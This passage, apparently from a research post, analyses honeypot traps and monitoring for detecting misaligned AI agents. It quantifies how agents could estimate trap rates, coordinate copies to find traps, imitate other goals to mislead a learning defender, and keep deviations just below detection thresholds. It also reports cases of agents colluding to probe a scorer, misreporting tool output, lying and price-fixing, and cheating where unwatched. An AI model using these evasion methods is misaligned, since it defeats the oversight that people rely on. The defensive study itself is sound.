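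An agent would also need a reason to believe the number it is told. A person can sometimes inspect an auditor's records or ask someone independent, but an AI agent may see only a sentence in its instructions, and a test could include the same sentence. A developer could publish its rule for selecting traps and let outsiders check that it follows the rule. This would help only if the agent could see their findings and tell that they were genuine.

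## Keeping traps effective while the agent learns

A defender that keeps its trap rate secret can't count on it staying secret, because every attempt whose outcome the agent sees is evidence about the rate. Suppose an agent believes that 10% of opportunities are traps and wants to check whether the figure is really 20%. A standard statistical formula gives the number of outcomes it has to see:

[(1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9) + 0.84 × √(0.2 × 0.8)) / (0.2 − 0.1)]² ≈ 86.

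The 1.96 limits the chance of a false conclusion to 5% if the rate is actually 10%, and the 0.84 gives the agent an 80% chance of detecting a rate of 20%. Bigger differences take fewer outcomes to detect, and about a dozen are enough to tell 10% from 40%.

If an agent works alone, loses access after its first alarm, and faces a trap rate of 10%, its chance of making 86 attempts without an alarm is about 1 in 8,600. But 86 copies of the agent that share what they see can get the answer from one attempt each, and about nine of them would set off alarms. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board and tried to learn how their evaluation's scorer worked, some through experiments that risked failing their own tasks.

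Experimenting can be worthwhile for a group of copies even when it isn't for a single agent. In the running example, with a gain of 10 and a loss of 40, suppose the copies think the trap rate is equally likely to be 10% or 40%. The average is 25%, above the break-even rate of 20%, so a lone agent behaves and never finds out whether that was the right choice. Copies with a common goal could instead make ten attempts as a test, at an expected loss of 25, and continue only if at most one attempt sets off an alarm. This rule earns them about 1.6 on average for each later opportunity, which makes up for the expected loss from the test after about 16 opportunities.

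If the agent learns the trap rate, this hurts the defender only when the rate is lower than the agent thought. But even a rate above break-even needs a margin, because an agent that learns from a sample can underestimate the rate. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (Muthukumar et al., 2019) shows that when the two sides' interests are not exactly opposed and the usual best commitment is random, that commitment is not robust against a follower that has seen only a limited number of outcomes. With 26 traps beside 100 real opportunities, an agent that estimates the rate from the share of traps in 86 outcomes would put it below 20% nearly half the time. The defender needs 39 traps to cut that to about one time in 20.

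### Slowing the agent down

Once the copies have identified a trap, it no longer counts towards the rate. If they know 10 of the 26 traps, the other 16 are only 14% of the 116 opportunities still in doubt, and misbehaving is worthwhile again. The copies can also learn which opportunities are real. When one copy misuses an opportunity and no alarm follows, all the copies know that it is probably safe, while the defender doesn't know that anything happened. The defender should therefore move its traps and change the real opportunities on a schedule, without waiting for alarms.

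New traps also have to differ from the old ones. Anthropic did not report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of tests made up of many similar variants of three scenarios, about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. In an explanation quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic said that the model often remarked that it was being tested, and that it expected the model to have recognised the scenarios even when it didn't say so. Writing a new scenario takes much more work than changing the details of an old one.

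Varying the trap rate makes old observations less useful to the agent. For deterrence, a steady rate above break-even is usually better, because an agent that notices a low period can misbehave during it. Variation is better suited to catching agents. A defender could keep the rate at 5% and raise it to 40% for short stretches. During those stretches, an agent used to the lower rate would set off an alarm in two attempts out of five. The stretches have to be short because the agent can notice the change after about seven outcomes.

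The defender can also delay its visible response to a sprung trap, so that the agent can't tell whether an attempt succeeded. But the agent keeps its access during the delay. At a trap rate of 10%, a delay of 20 attempts allows about 18 more harmful acts, unless the defender can move the agent to a sealed-off system without its noticing, much as Cheswick kept his intruder in one. Delay also weakens the penalty for an impatient agent. If the agent discounts the future by 1% per attempt, a loss of 40 that comes 20 attempts later counts as only 33, and the break-even trap rate rises from 20% to about 23%. If the defender responds to many attempts at once, the agent learns how many hit traps but not which ones, which helps hide the design of the traps but still reveals their rate.

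Limiting communication between copies of the agent means giving them no shared memory and no shared service where one could leave a message for another. This slows honest teamwork, which some tasks need, and it is easy to miss a channel. I would therefore calculate the number of traps as if every copy knew what any copy had seen, and treat isolation as extra protection. Isolation also doesn't stop later models from learning about old traps from published reports in their training data.

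### Learning what the agent wants

The defender also has to learn, because its calculations depend on what the agent would gain and lose. It can estimate this by changing its strategy and watching how the agent responds. For example, it sets the trap rate at 50%, then 25%, then 12.5%, and finds that the agent behaves at the first two rates but misbehaves at the third. Each trial halves the range in which the break-even rate can lie, so seven trials locate it to within one percentage point.

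*Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* (Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala) extends this idea to games with many strategies. Each of the attacker's options is its best reply to some region of the defender's possible strategies. The defender takes a strategy from each of two regions and keeps halving the line between them until it finds a point on a boundary. It then finds enough other points to determine the whole boundary. Once it has all the boundaries, it can calculate its best commitment. For security games, *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) gives a method whose number of trials grows roughly in proportion to the number of targets, rather than with the cube of that number as in the best earlier method.

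These methods assume that the defender sees every response. In a security game an attack is hard to miss, but an agent may misuse an unmonitored opportunity without anyone noticing. In a single trial with a trap rate of 12.5%, an agent that always misbehaves has to make 23 attempts before the chance of an alarm reaches 95%, and by then it has misused about 20 real opportunities.

Different agents may also want different things. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2015), in *Commitment Without Regrets*, let an adversary choose a new attacker each round from a known list of types. They measure the defender's performance by its regret, which is the payoff it would have had from the best fixed strategy, chosen with hindsight, minus the payoff it actually expects. With T rounds, n targets and k types, their bounds on regret are proportional to

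√(T × n² × k × log(nk)) if the defender learns each attacker's type, and

T^(2/3) × n × k × (log(nk))^(1/3) if it sees only which target the attacker chose.

Both bounds grow more slowly than T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, though this may take a long time. With three targets, two types and payoffs between −1 and 1, and assuming a constant of proportionality of 1, the first bound guarantees an average regret of 0.1 after about 3,200 rounds and the second after about 390,000. Later work has narrowed the gap. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) reports that a 2025 paper by Balcan and others achieved regret of about √T from partial information in a related class of games.

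A defender with a regret bound can still suffer a lot of harm, because the best fixed strategy may itself lose a lot and the defender makes most of its mistakes early. The bounds also require a list of the possible attacker types. Balcan and colleagues prove that if attackers can be of any type, regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*, drop the assumption that the defender knows each type's payoffs. If the defender sees only what the attackers do, then in some games every learning method has regret that grows exponentially with the number of bits needed to write the payoffs down, on the order of 2⁶⁴ for 32-bit numbers. If the defender also sees which type acted, regret of about √T is possible again. An AI company normally knows which model made an attempt and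 what instructions it had, but this would identify the type only if every run of that model with those instructions had the same goals.

### Agents that imitate another type

An agent that knows the defender is learning may give false answers. Letchford and colleagues rule this out by assuming that each round brings a new attacker, or that the attacker thinks only about the current round. Xu and colleagues also made the second assumption in their convergence result for honeypot shares. Neither assumption holds for copies of one model that share a goal.

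*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one guard and two targets. The defender loses 1 if an attack on either target succeeds. The attacker gains 3 from target A and 1 from target B, but nothing if the target is guarded. A defender that knew these payoffs would guard A 75% of the time. But if the attacker always acts as though A were worth only 1, the defender learns to guard each target half the time, and the attacker's expected payoff doubles.

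| Guard at A, guard at B | Attacker's behaviour | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75%, 25% | Honest, attacks A | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 50%, 50% | Imitates, attacks A | 1.50 | −0.50 |
| 50%, 49% | Imitates, has to attack B | 0.51 | −0.51 |

The defender can't detect the imitation, because an attacker that really valued both targets at 1 might behave exactly the same way. Gan and colleagues prove that, in security games generally, one of the attacker's best deceptions always leads the defender to its maximin strategy, the one that does best against the worst possible attacker. The defender could have calculated that strategy without learning anything.

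The last row of the table shows the remedy. The defender commits in advance to a policy for using what it learns, which here means guarding B slightly less than under the learned strategy. An attacker that really valued the targets equally would then attack B, so an imitator has to do the same to keep up the pretence. Deception no longer benefits the imitator, which gets 0.51 instead of the 0.75 it would get by being honest.

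The same trick would work in the earlier example of one reviewer and three systems, where an agent that wanted influence could expect 1.66 from a defender that knew its goals. If the agent pretended to want money, the defender would move the reviewer to the customer records and leave the training code almost unprotected, and the agent could expect about 9.3. Reducing coverage of the customer records by one percentage point would force the imitator to attack them, and at that coverage it would expect to lose by attacking.

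*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) studies a defender that knows the attacker's possible types and how likely each is. In one example, a patrol protects two conservation areas from a poacher of one of two types. The defender averages 0 if it ignores deception and 0.2475 with the best policy, compared with 0.25 if poachers were always honest. But the paper also proves that in larger games, even approximating the best policy is computationally intractable in the worst case.

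Haghtalab and colleagues use delay instead. If the defender waits D rounds before acting on what it sees, and the agent values each round at a fraction γ of the one before, then misleading the defender can gain the agent at most

γᴰ / (1 − γ).

If payoffs are between 0 and 1 and the agent's discount factor γ is 0.95, waiting about 150 rounds before using each response to adjust the traps brings the most the agent can gain later from a misleading response below 0.01, so its responses are nearly honest. With γ at 0.999, the delay has to be about 11,500 rounds. A model that expects its successors to share its goals might hardly discount the future, in which case no practical delay would make it honest.

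### Training on trap results

Training a model not to take the traps that catch it is risky, because the model can either stop misbehaving or learn to recognise traps and behave well only there. Suppose a model takes 30% of the traps before training and 3% afterwards. It might now misbehave a tenth as often everywhere, or it might recognise 90% of the traps and misuse real opportunities as often as before. Training that rewards the model only for its behaviour on traps does not favour the first outcome over the second.

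Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the best-documented case of evaluation awareness emerging during training. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes a search through the model's behaviour in the later stages of training, including the period when this awareness emerged. Most examples came from training environments about high-stakes alignment problems, where the model made remarks such as "This is a test of whether I will: Falsify financial documents". Li and colleagues note that the system card also reports a rise in stated awareness from 20% to 80% across training.

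Over that period the model's test results became excellent. In about 52,000 scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage a rival or frame a user, it acted deceptively twice. Outside testers who examined an early version wrote that they could not rule out that evaluation awareness explained part of its low deception rate. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* supports their concern, reporting that when Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising tests, the model misbehaved more in some cases. It was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models, so recognising tests can't account for the whole improvement.

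Results on a different training method, deliberative alignment, support the same conclusion. This method trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it acts. According to the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), the method substantially reduced scheming, but some covert actions remained, and part of the improvement reflected the model's awareness that it was being evaluated.

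In its 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found that the model stated its awareness of tests significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

None of this proves that training on traps causes models to recognise them. Models also become more capable during training, and a more capable model might recognise traps even if it never trained on them. Li and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 began to reason about the evaluation behind its tasks after training for capabilities alone.

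Keeping some traps out of training at least lets the developer measure the problem. In the example above, a model that had improved would take about 3% of the new traps, while one that had only learned to recognise the old ones would take up to 30%. The new traps must differ from the old ones in more than minor details, or the model may recognise both by the same signs. The drawback is that the developer can't train on what may be its best examples of misconduct.

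Held-out traps also lose their value if the developer uses them to choose between versions of a model. Suppose a trap catches a model, and the developer retrains the model on other data until a version passes. If each round of retraining is as likely to produce a version that recognises the trap as one that has stopped misbehaving, the version that passes has only a 50% chance of having stopped misbehaving. A developer that acts on a held-out trap's result should retire that trap and test the next version with a new one.

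Monitoring real work is another check, because a model can't do well there by recognising traps. When Anthropic used early versions of Sonnet 4.5 internally for programming, it ran an automated monitor on about 10% of the model's actions and found no more concerning behaviour than with earlier models. This is some evidence that the improvement was real, although the monitor was an older model and could have missed subtle misconduct.

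## Interpreting sprung and untouched traps

A sprung trap is evidence of misalignment only if misaligned agents spring it more often than aligned ones do. Suppose 5% of agents are misaligned, a misaligned agent springs a particular trap 30% of the time, and an aligned one springs it by mistake 0.5% of the time. Among 10,000 agents, 150 of the 500 misaligned ones and about 48 of the 9,500 aligned ones spring the trap. The probability that an agent that sprang it is misaligned is therefore 150/198, or 76%.

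The calculation is quicker with odds. The odds of misalignment start at 1 to 19, and the sprung trap multiplies them by 30/0.5, or 60. This multiplier is called the likelihood ratio.

The defender has to estimate how often a misaligned agent would touch the trap and how often an aligned agent would touch it by mistake. For the first rate, Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends a positive control, which is a reference model already known to have the problem. For traps, this could be an agent with a conflicting goal in its instructions. The second rate is harder to measure because nobody has an agent that is certain to be aligned. A cautious defender can use the highest plausible figure for it, which gives the lowest likelihood ratio.

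The number of traps also matters. Suppose a misaligned agent springs each trap 5% of the time, and an aligned agent springs each one 0.5% of the time by mistake. If an agent springs exactly one of 51 traps, that result is no evidence either way, because both kinds of agent have about a 20% chance of producing it. Reporting the sprung trap without the 50 untouched ones makes the agent look ten times more suspect than it is.

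### Why aligned agents touch traps

*Honeypots for AI Agents* describes several ways a planted password or key can set off an alarm when the agent has no hostile goals. Agents often run with all of a developer's permissions, so one may read a planted file while gathering context, or decide that the key in it is relevant to the task. An agent may also follow an instruction that someone hid in a web page or document. On a shared machine, another person may find the key and use it. An alarm that goes off when an agent uses the key is therefore better evidence of hostile goals than one that goes off when it reads the file.

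Careless work can also look like misconduct. In one test in *Propensity Inference* (2026), models had to review transcripts for cheating and decide whether a deployment should continue. Many recommended continuing despite the cheating, but often they had not read all the transcripts. Another test counted reporting apparent corporate espionage to the Justice Department as unsanctioned behaviour, though an aligned agent might well report it.

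Some agents break rules only to make their work look finished. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, used an AI judge to examine real coding sessions and found that 1.9% of the sessions in a public collection of about 5,000 contained a severe case of an agent weakening monitoring or review without permission. If agents without hostile goals sprang a trap for this behaviour 2% of the time, one sprung trap would raise the probability of a hostile goal to only 44%, though the behaviour would still need fixing.

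Very tempting bait makes this problem worse. The table starts from a 5% chance of misalignment and uses invented rates to show the updated chance after a single trap.

| Bait | Misaligned agent takes it | Aligned agent takes it | Chance if sprung | Chance if untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30% | 0.5% | 76% | 3.6% |
| Tempting | 60% | 5% | 39% | 2.2% |
| Very tempting | 90% | 45% | 10% | 0.9% |

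When bait is more tempting, taking it is weaker evidence that an agent is misaligned, and leaving it is stronger evidence that the agent is aligned, unless the agent left it because it suspected a trap. If aligned and misaligned agents take the bait equally often, neither result helps tell them apart.

Instructions can also tempt a model to misbehave. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a simulated vending-machine business in which the model, told to "do what it takes to maximize profits", fixed prices with competitors and lied to a customer about a refund. Anthropic was not certain how much that wording contributed.

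### Investigating before acting

At a 76% probability of misalignment, the defender should suspend the agent's access, which is easy to reverse, and investigate before doing anything permanent. The logs should show whether the task led the agent to the trap, whether it had read any planted instructions, and whether it tried to hide what it did. The defender can then rerun the session with narrower permissions or an explicit rule against using other keys. Suppose a misaligned agent would misbehave again in 60% of such reruns and an innocent one in 5%. If the agent misbehaves again, the probability of misalignment rises from 76% to 97%. If it behaves well, the probability falls to 57%. Rerunning the original session unchanged provides much less evidence, because whatever caused an innocent mistake is still there.

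A first impression of a model's behavior can be too suspicious or too charitable. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 sometimes misreported a tool's output when the output was wrong. In one case the tool returned 492, and the model claimed it had returned 491, the correct answer. This looked like deception, but when researchers traced the model's internal computation, they found that it had worked out the answer earlier and copied that instead of the tool's result. The behavior still wasn't entirely innocent, since the model's internal activity after the false report suggested that it registered the report as misleading.

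In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) at first attributed several cases of apparent cheating to grader errors because the model's explanations seemed honest. On a closer look, peralice found that the model had misstated the numbers in its own code.

Investigators should also find out what the agent thought the test was for. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six OpenAI models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a mistaken belief about what the test measured. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose and telling it an incorrect one shifted the results substantially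 in opposite directions. A sprung trap may therefore lead investigators to overestimate how often the agent would misbehave in real use.

### What untouched traps can show

An agent that comes across many traps and leaves them all untouched may be aligned. It may instead be deterred, because it thinks the trap rate is above its break-even rate, or it may have recognised the traps.

Suppose again that a misaligned agent takes each trap 5% of the time, and ignore mistakes by aligned agents. A misaligned agent has a chance of 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, of leaving 50 traps alone, so 50 untouched traps lower the probability that the agent is misaligned from 5% to 0.4%. But if half of misaligned agents recognise every trap, that probability falls only to 2.8%. Adding more traps helps rule out only the agents that don't recognise them, so the probability can't fall below about 2.6%.

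In general, if the initial probability of misalignment is q and a share s of misaligned agents avoid every trap, the lowest probability that untouched traps can reach is

q × s / (q × s + 1 − q).

| Misaligned agents that avoid every trap | After 50 untouched traps | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 0% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| 90% | 4.6% | 4.5% |
| All | 5% | 5% |

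This limit can determine whether trap results could ever justify deployment. Under Kaur's decision rule, a developer who considers deploying an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay should deploy only if the odds of the model being unsafe are at most 1 to 100, or about 1%. In the table, 50 traps are just enough to meet this threshold if 10% of misaligned agents avoid them all. If half of misaligned agents avoid them all, no number of traps is enough, and the developer needs another kind of evidence.

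The usual statistical bound hides this limit. If n trials produce no events, the 95% upper bound on the rate of events is

1 − 0.05^(1/n),

or roughly 3/n, known as the rule of three. For 50 untouched traps the bound is 5.8%, and for 520 it is 0.57%. It assumes that the trials are independent and that the agent is as likely to misbehave in a trial as in real use. An agent that recognises traps breaks the second assumption, so the bound then covers only its behaviour on traps.

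Traps built from the same template also violate the first assumption. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of trials per template and ρ is how strongly their results correlate. With 50 traps, ten from each of five templates, and a correlation of 0.1, the traps count as about 26 independent ones. If an agent that recognises one trap from a template recognises all ten, the correlation is 1 and the 50 traps count as five.

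An agent may leave traps untouched because it is deterred or because it recognises them, and different checks can reveal each. A deterred agent also behaves well when it has real opportunities to misbehave, but it should start to misbehave if it learns that traps have become rarer. An agent that recognises traps may already be misusing real opportunities, so the defender should compare its behaviour on traps with its behaviour on monitored real work.

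Peralice tried a small version of that comparison. Claude Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of the environments in a benchmark made of traps, and averaged about 10%, compared with about 30% for the next-best model. But it did cheat on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had exploitable flaws. In one trap where it often cheated, adding a line saying that the benchmark "measures agent behaviour" reduced cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line had barely affected the previous version, which went from 57% to 53%. The line gave the purpose of the test, which may be why it had an effect when Hsu and Arnesen's plain statement did not. Peralice spent a couple of days on this work, used only one ordinary task for comparison, and calls it very tentative. It still shows how a model could rarely cheat in traps but misbehave elsewhere.

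### The evaluator that declined to give a verdict

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests. For example, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, received two early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. Its preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment, but the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much without substantial further experiments. Those would have taken a long time to develop, so Apollo gave no formal assessment. According to the summary in Anthropic's system card, the testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment" of the model.

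This was a reasonable way to treat a clean result, although a serious failure would still have been worth reporting.

The UK AI Security Institute tested the same model for sabotage of safety research and found none. The model mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for two earlier models. But when shown a real and a simulated session, it identified the simulated one 80% of the time, more often than either earlier model. The lower rate of mentions therefore did not mean that the tests had become more convincing.

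### Controlling false alarms when the agent deviates only slightly

A misaligned agent can also misbehave so rarely that its alarms look like honest mistakes. Suppose an honest agent triggers a monitor by mistake in 1% of sessions, and a misaligned one misbehaves just often enough to raise that rate to 2%. No single alarm can expose it, so the auditor has to accumulate evidence over many sessions. But an auditor who runs an ordinary statistical test after every session, and stops at the first significant result, will eventually accuse almost any honest agent. Li and colleagues had to avoid the same problem in their rule for when to stop testing.

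*Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (Harris, Lee and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a game between an agent and an auditor. The agent chooses how far to depart from the intended behaviour and collects a reward until the auditor stops it. The auditor wants to stop it quickly, but must keep the chance of ever accusing an honest agent below a set level α, such as 5%.

After each session, the auditor calculates how likely the result was under the suspected misconduct, divided by how likely it was under honest behaviour. It multiplies these ratios together and raises the alarm when the product reaches 1/α, which here is 20. For an honest agent the product has an expected value of 1 however long the test runs, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The auditor can therefore check after every session. When the agent is misbehaving, the average wait for an alarm is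 roughly

ln(1/α) / D,

where D is the average logarithm of the ratio per session and measures how easy the misconduct is to distinguish from honest behaviour.

The table applies this formula to the example. The last column subtracts the agent's loss from doing the honest work, which is equivalent to 0.005 harmful acts per session.

| Sessions with an alarm | Average sessions until detection | Extra harmful acts by then | Agent's net gain |
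|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 2,700 | 14 | 0 |
| 2% | 770 | 7.7 | 3.8 |
| 3% | 230 | 4.6 | 3.4 |

Smaller deviations do more total harm because they slow detection more than they slow the harm. If the agent lost nothing by working honestly, it would do best by deviating as little as possible, and the harm it could do before detection would have no limit. Harris and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the agent does lose something by behaving honestly. It then has to deviate enough to make up for that loss, and its best choice is the deviation with the most reward per unit of D. In the example, this deviation sets off an alarm in slightly more than 2% of sessions.

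The auditor also has to test for a deviation of the right size. A test designed to detect alarms in 3% of sessions would probably never catch an agent that sets them off in 1.5%, because on average the product would shrink. Harris and colleagues' auditor therefore works out the agent's best strategy from its incentive and tests for that strategy.

The experiment concerned a company that charges by the length of a model's answers and secretly trains the model to write longer ones. The auditor knew the original model and the company's incentive, but not the altered model, so the auditor trained its own altered version to test against. With Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, this test detected the change after an average of 4.4 to 6.6 answers in three settings, with false alarms in 1–6% of trials. A test that averaged over many possible alterations took 6.2 to 20.4 answers, with false alarms in 9–20%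 of trials.

Detecting a misaligned agent would be harder. Every long answer gave the auditor some evidence, but most agent sessions contain no alarm. The auditor also had an exact copy of the honest model, while nobody has an aligned copy of an agent whose goals are in doubt. A defender would have to estimate the honest alarm rate from other models or carefully reviewed work, and the 5% guarantee would depend on the accuracy of that estimate.

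### What a report on trap results should state

Kaur reviewed nine public documents on frontier models and found only one harm result that gave both the exact number of harmful cases and the exact number of tests. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out another gap. Anthropic judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, but gave little or no indication of how it changed the model's behaviour. A report on trap results should state:

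- how many traps the agent came across, how many separate designs they used, and how many it sprang;
- what counted as springing a trap, and what the investigation of each case found;
- how often a model known to misbehave takes the same traps, and how often other models touch them by mistake;
- how well the agent can tell the traps from comparable real opportunities, and how its behaviour changes when it suspects a trap;
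- the trap rate and what the agent knew about it, so that readers can judge whether it was deterred;
- when the testers checked the results, and the chance of a false alarm over the whole test;
- whether the developer had used any of the traps to train the model or choose between versions;
- what monitoring of real work found over the same period.
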